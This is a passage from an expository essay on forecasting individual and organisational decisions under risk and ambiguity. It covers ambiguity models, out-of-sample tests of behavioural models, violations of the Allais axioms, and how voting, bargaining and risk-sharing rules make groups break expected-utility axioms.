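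Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth model in 2005. Here she also has a view about how likely each estimate is, written μ(p), and values an act by

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(Σ p(s)u(f(s))).

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility with an average probability. If φ flattens as it rises, the director dislikes not knowing which estimate is right. Suppose φ is the square root and she thinks the chance of approval is either 84% or 12%, with equal probability. The average is 48%, but she treats a bet on approval like a 40% chance and a bet on refusal like a 45% chance. These values match her answers as well as the maxmin model does.

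The two models treat new information differently. If a leak from the regulator makes 84% much more likely than 12%, the smooth model predicts that she will value approval more. The maxmin model predicts no change unless the leak removes an estimate from her set. However, the smooth model requires the forecaster to work out both μ and φ, and two answers are compatible with many combinations of them. Maxmin is a sensible start if she has said only what range she considers possible.

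When a gain is unlikely, people often prefer unknown odds to a known probability within their range of estimates, which the maxmin model cannot predict. A common remedy gives weight α to the worst estimate in that range and 1 − α to the best, much like the rule Ellsberg suggested in 1961. The forecaster then has to estimate α separately for likely gains, unlikely gains and losses, because attitudes to ambiguity differ among them.

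### Scores on choices the models had not seen

A model with more parameters will nearly always fit old choices better, so the fair comparison is an out-of-sample test, on new ones.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest built on this principle. The organisers published people's choices between two lotteries in each of 210 problems, including versions of the Allais and Ellsberg problems. Competitors had to predict what share of people would choose each option in 60 further problems. The organisers kept those results secret until the deadline. Twenty teams submitted models.

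The organisers converted each model's error into an equivalent number of observations. A score of 10 means that the model predicts a person's choice about as well as the average choice of ten other people who answered the same question. The winner, which scored 23.7, was a machine-learning algorithm whose inputs were the predictions of a behavioural model called BEAST and features based on the psychology behind it. A purely behavioural model, heavily based on BEAST, came second with 22.7, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth.

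BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". It assumes that people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the probability that they will regret their choice, and that four other tendencies have weaker effects. It uses neither expected utility nor a weighting function. Plonsky and colleagues compared it with better-known theories on the problems with known odds, using only the choices people made before they received feedback. They fitted the theories to 182 problems and tested them on 48 others. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points.

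| | Typical error alone | Equivalent observations alone | Typical error with machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10.0 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 14.1 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Decision by sampling | 20.8 | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 37.5 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Priority heuristic | 48.8 | 0.6 | 19.4 |

Decision by sampling assumes that people judge an amount by its rank among others they can recall. The priority heuristic assumes that they compare options one feature at a time. The most important lesson comes from the two rows for prospect theory. Without noise, the theory has to predict that everybody will choose the same option, and its typical error is 37.5 points. Adding noise cuts the error to 14.1 points, a much larger improvement than switching from prospect theory with noise to BEAST.

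BEAST had some advantages. It was trained on more problems than its rivals, including those with feedback and unknown odds, and Ido Erev, one of the organisers, had helped to develop it. But its designers built it mainly for choices with feedback, which this comparison left out. The table has no row for expected utility with noise, the simplest candidate, so a forecaster can't use it to see how much prospect theory improves on that model. The table also doesn't compare the two models for unknown odds.

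Theory still seems to help prediction when large data sets are available. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, trained machine-learning algorithms on large sets of choices, constraining them so that they would help to find theories as well as make predictions. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, then tested the contest winner, now called BEAST-GB, on two large data sets. They report that it predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in experimental settings it had not seen, more accurately than simply carrying results over from one setting to another. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*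 (2025) combines BEAST with language models for lotteries described in words.

These results are a good reason to use a hybrid model to predict what share of a large group will choose an option in a laboratory problem, but they are a weaker guide to predicting one manager's choices. Even if you correctly forecast that 60% of people will take the sure thing, you don't know whether she is among them, and a machine-learning system cannot learn her habits from a dozen answers. All the problems were also choices between lotteries with modest prizes, so "unseen settings" does not include decisions such as mergers.

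### How far the parameters vary

A forecaster with no data on the manager can compare the 1992 parameters with later estimates before using them. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collects 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. It leaves out loss aversion, which an earlier meta-analysis covered.

The average estimate for gains corresponds to a power of 0.67, a more cautious utility function than the 1992 one. For weighting, they used a version that works with odds:

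w(p)/(1 − w(p)) = δ(p/(1 − p))^γ.

Here γ measures how strongly people respond to differences in probability (1 means they respond fully), and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The averages were 0.68 for γ and 0.98 for δ. On average, people respond too little to differences in probability but are neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

The direction of this result is very dependable. Imai and colleagues put the probability that a new study would find γ below 1 at 99.2%. The size is less dependable. Differences in how studies measured choices, whom they tested, where, and with what rewards explained about half the variation in the curvature of utility, but only about a fifth of the variation in γ and δ.

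This spread can change a forecast. With the average values, the model predicts a reversal in the common ratio pair when the smaller prize is between about $2,430 and $3,260. With the 1992 values, the range is $2,270 to $3,535. Both sets predict a reversal at $3,000, but at $3,400 the 1992 values predict a reversal and the averages predict the safer option both times. Averages over whole studies probably vary less than individuals do, so the spread for one manager will be wider still.

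How researchers asked their questions predicted the estimates better than anything else. The estimated curvature of utility was 0.25 lower when people worked through a list to find the sure amount equal to a gamble than when they chose between two options. That difference is most of the average curvature of 0.33. Studies that ask different questions may also differ in other ways, so the question format may not cause the whole gap. The gap is another reason to use direct choices when the aim is to predict choices.

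### Patterns that no leading model explains

Better estimates would not help if the formula itself were wrong, and recent evidence suggests that it is, at least for some odds. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, noticed that researchers had often tested the two Allais effects at the odds that made them famous. About a third of the common ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's 80% and 25%, and 42% of the common consequence experiments used Allais's own odds. In common consequence experiments with Allais's odds, the Allais pattern was more common than the reverse pattern by 17 points on average, but with other odds the reverse pattern was more common by 3 points.

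McGranaghan and colleagues therefore recruited 2,102 people online and covered 20 combinations of odds. They linked the two effects through three questions, shown here for one combination with the average answers.

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| What prize, won with a 50% chance, is as good as $15 for sure? | $38 |
| What prize, won with a 10% chance alongside an 80% chance of $15, is as good as $15 for sure? | $29 |
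| What prize, won with a 10% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $15? | $33 |

Under expected utility, all three answers should be the same, because each question reduces to u(15) = 0.5u(prize). A higher answer means that people need a larger prize to gamble. The difference between $38 and $33 is the usual common ratio effect, since people gamble more readily when the odds are lower. The difference between $29 and $33 is the reverse of the common consequence effect. The difference between $38 and $29 shows a preference for mixtures. People who are indifferent between $15 for sure and a 50% chance of $38 would rather have an 80% chance of $15 with a 10% chance of $38 than either one. Under expected utility, a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both.

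Across all 20 combinations, each preference depended on different features of the odds.

| | When the average preference was strong | When it was weak or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | The odds shrank to a tenth | It vanished when the odds shrank only to a half or to 80% |
| Common consequence | The original gamble had an 80% or 90% chance of the top prize, though the effect was small | It reversed when that chance was 30% or 50% |
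| Liking for mixtures | The chance of the top prize was low and the odds shrank a lot | It was close to zero near the famous odds |

Prospect theory, two models of disappointment and a model of loss aversion all predict the usual direction for both Allais effects at their standard parameter values, whatever the odds. Even with unusual values of their main parameter, none of them can combine a usual common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures. People's stated amounts and their direct choices led to the same conclusions. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers picked prizes for the direct choices so that the distortions from noise would roughly cancel.

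Prospect theory predicted that the manager would choose Project A because it values a 90% chance of 4 million so much less than a certain 4 million. But the common ratio preference disappeared, on average, when the odds shrank to 80%, and shrinking them to 90% is a smaller change. The evidence therefore favours expected utility's forecast that she will choose Project B, although the participants were young adults playing for tens of dollars. For a choice between long shots, where the odds are perhaps a tenth of those in the questions she answered, the evidence favours adjusting the forecast towards the riskier option.

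McGranaghan and colleagues propose a new model called upside potential. It starts with expected utility and adds the chance of winning anything, multiplied by an expected valuation of the winnings. The model can therefore favour mixing a little of the gamble into the sure thing, which brings in a larger prize while keeping the total chance of winning high. It allows 7 of the 13 consistent combinations of preferences, and those 7 make up an estimated 81% of people's preferences once noise is removed. But the researchers devised the model after seeing the results and fitted it to the same data, so it hasn't yet passed an out-of-sample test. For now, forecasters should treat it only as a candidate.

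Individuals also differed far more than the averages suggest. The most common combination was one that no leading model explains, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers repeated questions and estimated that 31% of the variation in the measured common ratio preference came from real differences in preference and the rest from noise.

### Fitting, comparing and reporting

The questions should match the real decision and include some on which the candidate models disagree. The two models in the earlier table predict different choices between $2,700 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. They predict the same choice when the sure amount is $1,500, so that question can't help show which model is better. Some questions should appear several times, so that the forecaster can estimate the noise in the answers.

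Next, the forecaster sets aside all the answers to one kind of question and uses them to test the models. A random tenth of the answers would be too easy a test, because each question would resemble others used for fitting. If the real decision is between two uncertain projects, the forecaster might fit the models to choices that include a sure thing and test them on choices that don't.

Three candidate models are enough for one person: always choosing the higher average payoff, expected utility with noise, and prospect theory with noise. For each, a computer finds the parameters that make her observed answers most probable. A hybrid such as BEAST-GB is worth adding when the aim is to predict a group. When the odds are unknown, an ambiguity model is worth adding only if her answers for the event happening and for it not happening don't add up to 100%.

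The candidates can be compared by their error, which is the average squared difference between the probability a model gave to an option and the outcome, counted as 1 if she chose that option and 0 if she didn't. Always saying 50% gives an error of 0.25. If repeated questions show that she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model would have an error of 0.16. A model with an error of 0.18 has therefore reduced the error by 0.07 out of a possible 0.09, or 78%. Drew Fudenberg and his colleagues call this share the model's completeness. It keeps a forecaster from blaming a model for variation that nobody could predict. It doesn't show whether the model is so flexible that it would have fitted any answers, so the score should come from the answers set aside. If the simpler model does about as well on those, it is the better choice.

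An estimate for one person also needs adjusting towards the average. McGranaghan and colleagues found that people's stated amounts predicted their choices more closely after this adjustment. Suppose that people on average need $5 more to gamble in the first question of a common ratio pair than in the second, and the manager says she needs $25 more. If only 31% of the variation in people's answers is real, the best guess for her is 5 + 0.31 × (25 − 5), or about $11. Asking her the pair four times and averaging her answers would raise the reliable share to about 64% if her errors are independent, which would move the estimate closer to her average answer.

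Finally, the report should give a probability and show how much of the uncertainty comes from the data and how much from the choice of model. To measure the uncertainty from the data, the forecaster can draw many random samples from the manager's answers, with repetition, refit the model to each and see how far the forecast moves. To show the uncertainty from the choice of model, the report can list each model's forecast. Suppose that expected utility gives Project B a 60% chance and prospect theory gives it 35%. If the scores and the evidence on small changes in odds lead the forecaster to give expected utility twice as much weight, the combined forecast is 52%. A board that sees only this figure might think the forecaster is confident that the odds are about even, when the figure is an average of two very different forecasts. Asking the manager to choose between two imaginary projects with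 the same odds as the real ones would then improve the forecast more than refining either model.

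## How an organisation can break the axioms when none of its members does

Even with a good model of every director, a forecaster can't predict what a board will do without knowing its decision rule, the procedure that turns the members' views into one choice. The same directors may choose one project by majority vote, another after bargaining, and none if everyone has to agree. If the chief executive decides and the board only approves, the forecaster only needs to model the chief executive.

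To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose that every member maximises expected utility and, for now, that they all agree on the odds, though they may want different things. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) points out that managers' utilities often vary considerably even within one firm.

### Majority voting

Suppose a board votes on two options at a time, P and Q, and then votes again after both have been mixed with the same third lottery R. For director i, the difference between the options becomes

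Uᵢ(αP + (1−α)R) − Uᵢ(αQ + (1−α)R) = α(Uᵢ(P) − Uᵢ(Q)).

Since α is positive, nobody's difference changes sign. Every director votes as before and the same option wins, so majority voting satisfies independence.

It can break transitivity, however. Three directors have the following utilities for three ways to spend a budget.

| | Factory | Takeover | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
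| Brandt | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chen | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The factory beats the takeover with votes from Ahmed and Chen. The takeover beats the laboratory with votes from Ahmed and Brandt, and the laboratory beats the factory with votes from Brandt and Chen. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the chair puts one pair to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins. A forecaster who knows all nine utilities but not the order of the votes can't predict the result.

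The same board would also prefer drawing lots to choosing any single project. An equal chance of each project gives every director an expected utility of 0.47, so the draw beats each project by two votes to one. No individual who maximises expected utility prefers a draw to every option in it, so an outsider might conclude that the board violates independence, when it actually violates transitivity.

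Cycles arise only when directors disagree in fairly complex ways. They can't arise if the directors care only about the firm's money and every project yields nothing, 4 million or 10 million. With u(0) = 0 and u(10 million) = 1 for every director, they differ only in u(4 million). The difference in expected utility between two projects is then a linear function of u(4 million), so it changes sign at most once as that number rises. If the number of directors is odd, the one with the middle value is therefore always on the winning side, and the board chooses as she would alone. For example, if three directors have values of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7, a 90% chance of 4 million is worth 0.405, 0.54 and 0.63 to them, while an even chance of 10 million is worth 0.5 to each. The 90% chance wins by two votes to one. Majority voting is therefore most likely to upset a forecast when the projects benefit different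 departments or regions, and much less likely to when directors differ only in caution.

### Unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, the group leaves the status quo only for an option that no member considers worse and at least one considers better. This rule preserves transitivity. It also preserves independence, because mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change how any member ranks them. But it breaks completeness, because it can leave two options unranked. If one partner wants to merge and the other wants to stay separate, the partnership ranks neither option above the other nor treats them as equally good, and it keeps whichever it already has.

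*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, an online post, gives an example of how this can make a group miss a gain. Someone who refuses to swap a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to swap a pepper for two mushrooms, because the two trades together would gain her a mushroom. But suppose a committee has one member who loves mushrooms and another who loves peppers, and accepts only trades that leave every member at least as well off. It may refuse both trades and so miss a certain gain, but the same rule means that nobody can lead it into a certain loss.

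Another online essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, builds on the same idea. A market of utility-maximising traders can't be exploited in this way, even though the market as a whole doesn't maximise a utility function. Conversely, any system that has incomplete preferences and can't be exploited can be modelled as a committee of utility-maximising "subagents". If a firm refuses to move from A to B and would also refuse to move from B to A, a forecaster might therefore look for two people with vetoes, even if the organisation chart doesn't show them.

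A group that needs unanimity can also accept a coin toss between two options it would reject. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) describes a couple who could play tennis in the Bahamas or go shopping in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than take the other's holiday. Suppose each gives the favoured trip a utility of 3, the other trip −1 and staying at home 0. They reject both trips because one of them would always rather stay at home, but a coin toss between the trips has an expected utility of 1 for each, so they accept it.

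Pratt and Zeckhauser count this as a violation of independence by the couple. That is right if each refusal means that the couple prefers home, because a mixture of two options worse than home should also be worse than home. If the refusals mean only that the couple couldn't agree, completeness fails instead. On either reading, the forecast is that a group that has turned down two proposals may still accept a random draw between them.

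### Bargaining

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers will settle on the option with the highest product of their expected utilities, each measured from what that person gets if the talks fail. Suppose one option gives two partners utilities of (1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). Both products are zero, so the options rank equally. A coin toss between them gives each partner an expected utility of 0.5, so its product is 0.25 and it ranks above both. Under the independence axiom, a mix of two equally good options can't be better than either, so Nash's rule breaks the axiom.

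*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that this happens because the rule multiplies one weighted sum by another. If the partners choose the first option with probability q, the product is q(1−q), which peaks at q = ½. A single person's expected utility is a straight line in q, so it can never be highest only in the middle.

The same rule can produce a reversal much like Allais's. Two partners, Ito and Lund, are choosing a site for their office.

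| | Ito | Lund | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| North site | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| South site | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| North site, with a 50% chance of the contract | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| South site, with a 50% chance of the contract | 7 | 2 | 14 |

They first choose the north site. Then they learn of an even chance that a client will offer them a contract. It would replace the office plan and be worth 10 to Ito and nothing to Lund. The contract would be the same whichever site they had picked, so independence requires them to stay with the north site. Neither partner changes his mind about the sites, but they switch to the south one because Ito already stands to gain from the contract, and the south site gives Lund more of what he wants if the contract isn't offered.

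If the contract falls through and they bargain again, they will go back to the north site. The forecaster therefore has to know whether their agreement is binding.

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a forum post, describes a similar effect in a whole economy. People who care a lot about some event may spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence over what happens if it never comes. In a firm, a division might use up its goodwill with the board on plans for a merger, then lose the argument about what the firm should do if there is no merger.

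### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

An organisation that always maximises the same weighted sum of its members' expected utilities breaks none of the axioms, because that sum is the expected value of the utility function a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that nothing else will do if the organisation is also to respect its members' unanimous views. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the conditions. Every member satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so does the organisation. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, the organisation is too. If at least one member prefers P to Q and nobody prefers Q to P, the organisation prefers P. There are then positive weights and a constant b such that, for every lottery P,

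W(P) = a₁U₁(P) + a₂U₂(P) + … + aₙUₙ(P) + b.

Harsanyi's original proof was faulty, according to Coulhon and Mongin (1989), who supplied another.

An organisation that obeys the axioms in any other way must therefore sometimes overrule all its members. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides what two people receive.

| | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
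| Option M | 9 and 81 | 81 and 9 | 45 |
| Option N | 25 and 64 | 64 and 25 | 44.5 |

Both people prefer M. But suppose the organisation penalises unequal results by adding up the square roots of their utilities. However the coin lands, the total is 12 for M and 13 for N, so the organisation chooses N.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because each member's utility scale is arbitrary. Doubling one member's utilities and halving her weight leaves the organisation's choices the same. The economist Amartya Sen objected for related reasons to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to support utilitarianism, since these utilities need not measure anyone's welfare. That dispute doesn't matter to a forecaster, who only needs the weights to capture influence and can estimate them from past decisions on which the members disagreed. But the weights must stay fixed. If a director who lost the last argument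 gets more say in the next one, the organisation isn't using a weighted sum in the theorem's sense.

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection concerns fairness. An organisation can give a prize to A for certain or toss a coin between A and B. If the winner's utility is 1, the loser's is 0 and both people have equal weight, their expected utilities sum to 1 in both cases. An organisation that ranks options by this sum would therefore be indifferent. Diamond thought it should toss the coin, to give B a "fair shake". He concluded that expected utility theory should not apply to social choices.

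Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standard of rationality as an individual, but Sen noted that this assumes the point in dispute. Harsanyi's better reply was that the "great lottery of life" had already decided whether A or B would be in the favoured position, so a second lottery adds no fairness. Few people who have just lost a promotion would accept this argument. The economist Mark Machina defended a mother who has one present and two children, and who would rather draw lots than give it directly to either child. Many people share her preference, whether or not it is rational. If an organisation would rather draw lots for a scarce post than assign it directly, a fixed weighted sum of the members' utilities for getting the post will not predict its choices.

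### When the members disagree about the odds

So far the members have agreed on every probability. Suppose instead that three of them disagree about Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. They put the probability of drawing black at 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the organisation values each bet by the lowest of their three estimates.

| Bet | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Organisation |
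|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The organisation bets on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". These are the usual Ellsberg choices, but no member has both preferences. Member 1 prefers red and "red or yellow", Member 3 prefers black and "black or yellow", and Member 2 is indifferent in both choices. Their estimates of the probability of black average 1/3, so an organisation that used the average would also be indifferent.

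This rule is maxmin expected utility, with the members' opinions in place of one person's set of estimates. A credit committee follows it if the most pessimistic member's valuation always prevails. Under this rule, three directors who put the chance that a regulator approves a merger at 40%, 48% and 55% would together value bets on approval and refusal at 40% and 45%, as the ambiguity-averse director did earlier. The forecaster can tell the two cases apart by questioning the directors separately and checking whether each person's two answers add up to 100%. The difference matters because new evidence that brought the directors into agreement would remove the board's apparent ambiguity aversion, whereas a director who dislikes unknown odds might stay cautious.

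### Combining beliefs and values

An organisation that ranks plans by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities can still break one of Savage's axioms when the members disagree about both the odds and what they want. Suppose two partners have equal weight, and A puts the chance of approval at 60% while B puts it at 40%. In the sum, A's utility after approval has a weight of 0.3 and B's has 0.2. After a refusal, the weights are 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. The firm will therefore plan to favour A if the regulator approves and B if it refuses, although neither partner's own tastes depend on the regulator's decision. The firm's choices still satisfy the sure-thing principle, but they violate Savage's requirement that the ranking of outcomes be the same whatever happens. Without that requirement, the forecaster can't read a probability from those choices.

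Mongin and Pivato explain why a cleverer formula doesn't help. Suppose that two members and their organisation all satisfy Savage's axioms, the organisation respects unanimous preferences, and the members rank at least one pair of options the same way. If the members' utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical. The conflict remains without the sure-thing principle, even if the organisation only has to prefer an option that is better in every state of the world. Replacing expected utility with most ambiguity models therefore won't resolve it.

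The trouble comes from what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. In a starker version of his example, a contract gives partner A a utility of 20 if the regulator approves and −20 if it refuses, and gives partner B the reverse. A puts the probability of approval at 0.6, and B puts the probability of refusal at 0.6, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 and wants to sign. They agree only because their forecasts are opposed. If they shared a forecast, one would expect to lose exactly what the other expected to gain.

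Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that an organisation should have to follow its members' unanimous preferences only between options whose odds they all agree on. The organisation can then satisfy Savage's axioms. Its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

Averaging members' probabilities can waste information, however. Suppose two engineers think a fault has one of three causes, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One then rules out the third cause and the other rules out the first. Each now gives the second cause a probability of about 4%, so the average is also about 4%, although their findings together prove it is the right one. To predict what a committee will believe, a forecaster has to know whether its members exchange evidence or only conclusions.

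### Partners who share a risk

The problem is less severe for partners who care only about money and can divide it as they like, a group Robert Wilson called a syndicate. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) showed that, in a special case, a syndicate acts like an individual whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of its members. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) took up the general problem, and Pratt and Zeckhauser later completed the solution.

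The conditions concern each partner's risk tolerance, an amount of money that is larger for people who accept larger risks. If the partners agree on the odds, the group acts as one expected-utility maximiser when each partner's tolerance at wealth w has the form

bw + aᵢ,

with the same b for everyone. They should then split all gains and losses in fixed proportions, after any side payments. The group's own tolerance is bw plus the sum of all the aᵢ, and its choices don't depend on how the partners divide the proceeds.

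The simplest case is b = 0, where u(x) = −e^(−x/t) and t is the tolerance. Take three partners with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 million, and a project that is equally likely to gain 4 million or lose 2 million. None of them would take it alone. Together they have a tolerance of 6 million, which makes the project as good as a sure gain of about 280,000. All three benefit if they take shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. With equal thirds and no side payments, the most cautious partner would refuse. A forecaster who asked each partner about the whole project, or assumed an equal split, would wrongly predict a rejection.

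A risk tolerance of 6 million would not be unusual for a business. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* cites a rule of thumb from Walls and colleagues that an oil exploration unit's risk tolerance is about a quarter of its annual budget, which would be 6 million for a unit that spends 24 million a year.

Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that if the partners' utility functions don't share this common shape, then at almost every level of wealth there are two gambles that the group would reject separately, although it would accept a coin toss between them. Each gamble suits a different partner, and the toss balances their interests, as it did for the couple's holiday. The proof doesn't show that a group will often meet such gambles, and Pratt and Zeckhauser allow that this behaviour may be rare in practice.

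When the partners disagree about the odds, they all need constant tolerances (b = 0) for the group to behave simply. The group's probability is then a geometric average of theirs, with more weight on the more tolerant partners. If two equally tolerant partners put approval at 80% and 50%, their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the group acts on odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the partners can bet against each other on the regulator's decision and the group ranks only its total profits, not every way of distributing them. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected part of Wilson's work by showing that, when beliefs differ, linear sharing is sufficient for a syndicate but not always necessary.

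### Finding the rule

A forecaster can start with the organisation's written decision rule, but a board that formally decides by majority may vote only once everyone agrees. Records of past disagreements are more informative, especially if the forecaster can ask the members separately what they wanted.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, outline a similar approach for an AI system that has to serve a committee. The system would fit a model of several interacting agents, with shared or differing goals, to the committee's past behaviour and use it to predict future decisions. They compare this to how a good chief executive considers the size of each shareholder's investment and how opinions will change during a meeting. The proposal is untested, and a flexible model of many people needs far more data than one board usually provides.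 With few records, the forecaster can instead look for the signs in the table, but choice noise can produce some of them and a preference for drawing lots is consistent with several rules.

| Decision rule | Axiom broken | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | None | The choices match her own, whatever the others want |
| Majority vote on pairs | Transitivity | The winner depends on the order of the votes |
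| Unanimity | Completeness | The group keeps whichever option it already has, even when it could gain by moving |
| Highest product of expected utilities | Independence | An outcome common to both options changes the choice, usually in favour of whoever would lose from that outcome |
| Fixed weighted sum, same odds for everyone | None | The group never prefers a draw to every option in it |
| Lowest estimate in the group | Sure-thing principle | The group's values for a bet on an event and a bet against it add up to less than 100%, while each member's add up to 100% |
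| Fixed weighted sum, different odds | Savage's requirement that the ranking of outcomes stay the same whatever happens | The group plans to favour each member in the event that he or she considers more likely |
| Risk sharing among partners with differently shaped utilities | Completeness | The group rejects two gambles but accepts a coin toss between them |

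## What experiments and records show about teams, professionals and firms

Some members of a board will break the axioms whatever rule the board uses, so a forecaster needs to know whether discussion, experience or company procedure corrects the two failures. The best-controlled evidence comes from small groups of students. Evidence from executives and firms is more relevant to a forecaster but harder to interpret, because a manager's choices also reflect her pay, her boss and her targets.

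### Teams and the Allais choices

Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are groups more (or less) consistent than individuals?*, tested pairs of people for the common ratio effect. The choices partners agreed on were inconsistent in almost the same way as individuals' choices. The researchers also looked for signs that working with a partner made people more consistent individually, and with one exception they found none. Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro reported in 2005 that households also violated expected utility about as often as individuals.

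Neither member of a pair can outvote the other, so experiments with pairs can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of voting. Researchers in Rotterdam separated the two with 156 students in groups of three. Everyone first chose alone. Some groups then decided by majority and others had to agree unanimously, while a control group went on choosing individually. Finally, everyone chose alone again. Each student received €5 plus the outcome of one choice. If it was a group choice, all three members received the same amount.

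The table shows how the students answered alone at the start.

| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option both times | 18% | 29% |
| Riskier option both times | 32% | 22% |
| Safer, then riskier (the Allais pattern) | 5% | 41% |
| Riskier, then safer (the reverse pattern) | 45% | 8% |

About half the answers in each test broke the independence axiom, but the violations in one test went in the opposite direction to those in the other. Deciding in groups made answers no more consistent in the common consequence test and less consistent in the common ratio test, where groups chose the safer option half as often as individuals did and showed the Allais pattern more often.

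To test whether discussion had caused the shift, the researchers used the students' first answers to work out how each group would have voted without talking. The simulated votes showed almost the same shift as the real groups. The shift disappeared when the students chose alone again. Voting had therefore produced it, and hardly any students had changed their minds about the gambles.

The researchers show how this can happen with an example in which 30% of people always take the safer option, 30% always take the riskier one and 40% show the Allais pattern. Although 60% of people satisfy expected utility, 70% want the safer option in the first question and 70% want the riskier one in the second. A random group of three that decides by majority vote will show the Allais pattern unless at least two members always play safe or at least two always gamble. Each case has a 21.6% chance, so 56.8%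 of groups break the axiom, compared with 40% of individuals.

Majority voting can also reduce violations of the independence axiom. If 40% of people always take the safer option and the other 60% split evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, 43.2% of three-person groups break the axiom, compared with 60% of individuals.

Majority voting preserved independence in the previous section because every director obeyed the axiom, so nobody's vote changed. A single director who violates it can make the board violate it too. Suppose two of five directors always prefer the safer project, two always prefer the riskier one, and the fifth shows the Allais pattern. The board votes three to two for the safer project in the first question and three to two for the riskier one in the second. A forecaster could predict this reversal by counting the votes on each question, but would miss it by assuming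 that four consistent directors make a consistent board.

Discussion did help the Rotterdam students with another kind of question, a choice between two lotteries in which one was simply better. The better lottery paid €35 where the other paid €30, and €10 in two places where the other paid €5, but the layout hid this. At first, only about 40% of students in the control group chose it. In nearly 40% of the groups that discussed their choices, somebody explained why one lottery had to be better. Those groups improved, and their members still chose better when they were alone again. Groups in which nobody made the argument did no better than the control group.

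A colleague can prove to a director that she has misread a table of payoffs, but nobody can prove in the same way that she should not value certainty. In an earlier experiment, Savage's argument for the sure-thing principle changed the minds of about half the people who had violated it. An analyst who makes that argument to a board might therefore have some effect, even though open discussion among students did not.

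The Rotterdam groups consisted of students with equal status who talked for a few minutes about small prizes. All the groups that needed unanimity reached it, but a board with real conflicts of interest often won't. The experiment is good evidence about how votes combine preferences, but weak evidence about how months of argument or a powerful chair would affect a group's choices.

### Teams and unknown odds

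Groups seem to reduce the second failure more than the first. In *Group decisions under ambiguity*, Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014) had people choose alone, alone after a discussion with two others, and in groups of three. Groups were more likely than individuals to be neutral towards ambiguity, and less likely to avoid it or seek it.

Some of the groups' greater neutrality towards ambiguity could arise without anyone changing their mind. If half the population avoids ambiguity, 30% are neutral and 20% seek it, and each group of three follows its middle member, then about 40% of groups will be neutral, 50% will avoid ambiguity and 10% will seek it. But Keck and colleagues also found more neutrality among people who chose alone after the discussion. Voting can't explain that, so the discussion probably changed some preferences.

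The directors who avoid ambiguity most may not change in this way. *Collective Choices Under Ambiguity*, a later study of groups, describes a 2013 experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which each participant talked to one other. More participants became neutral towards ambiguity, but only when they could earn money by persuading the other person. Those who became neutral had mostly sought ambiguity or answered incoherently before, and fewer had avoided it.

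Responsibility for other people's money may counteract the effect of discussion. In *Collective Choices Under Ambiguity*, participants chose between an urn with a 45% chance of a prize and one with an unknown chance. They decided alone or in groups of three, where the majority, two members picked at random, or one member made the choice. Most people's attitudes to ambiguity were the same however the decision was made, but responsibility for the others tended to make people more averse to ambiguity.

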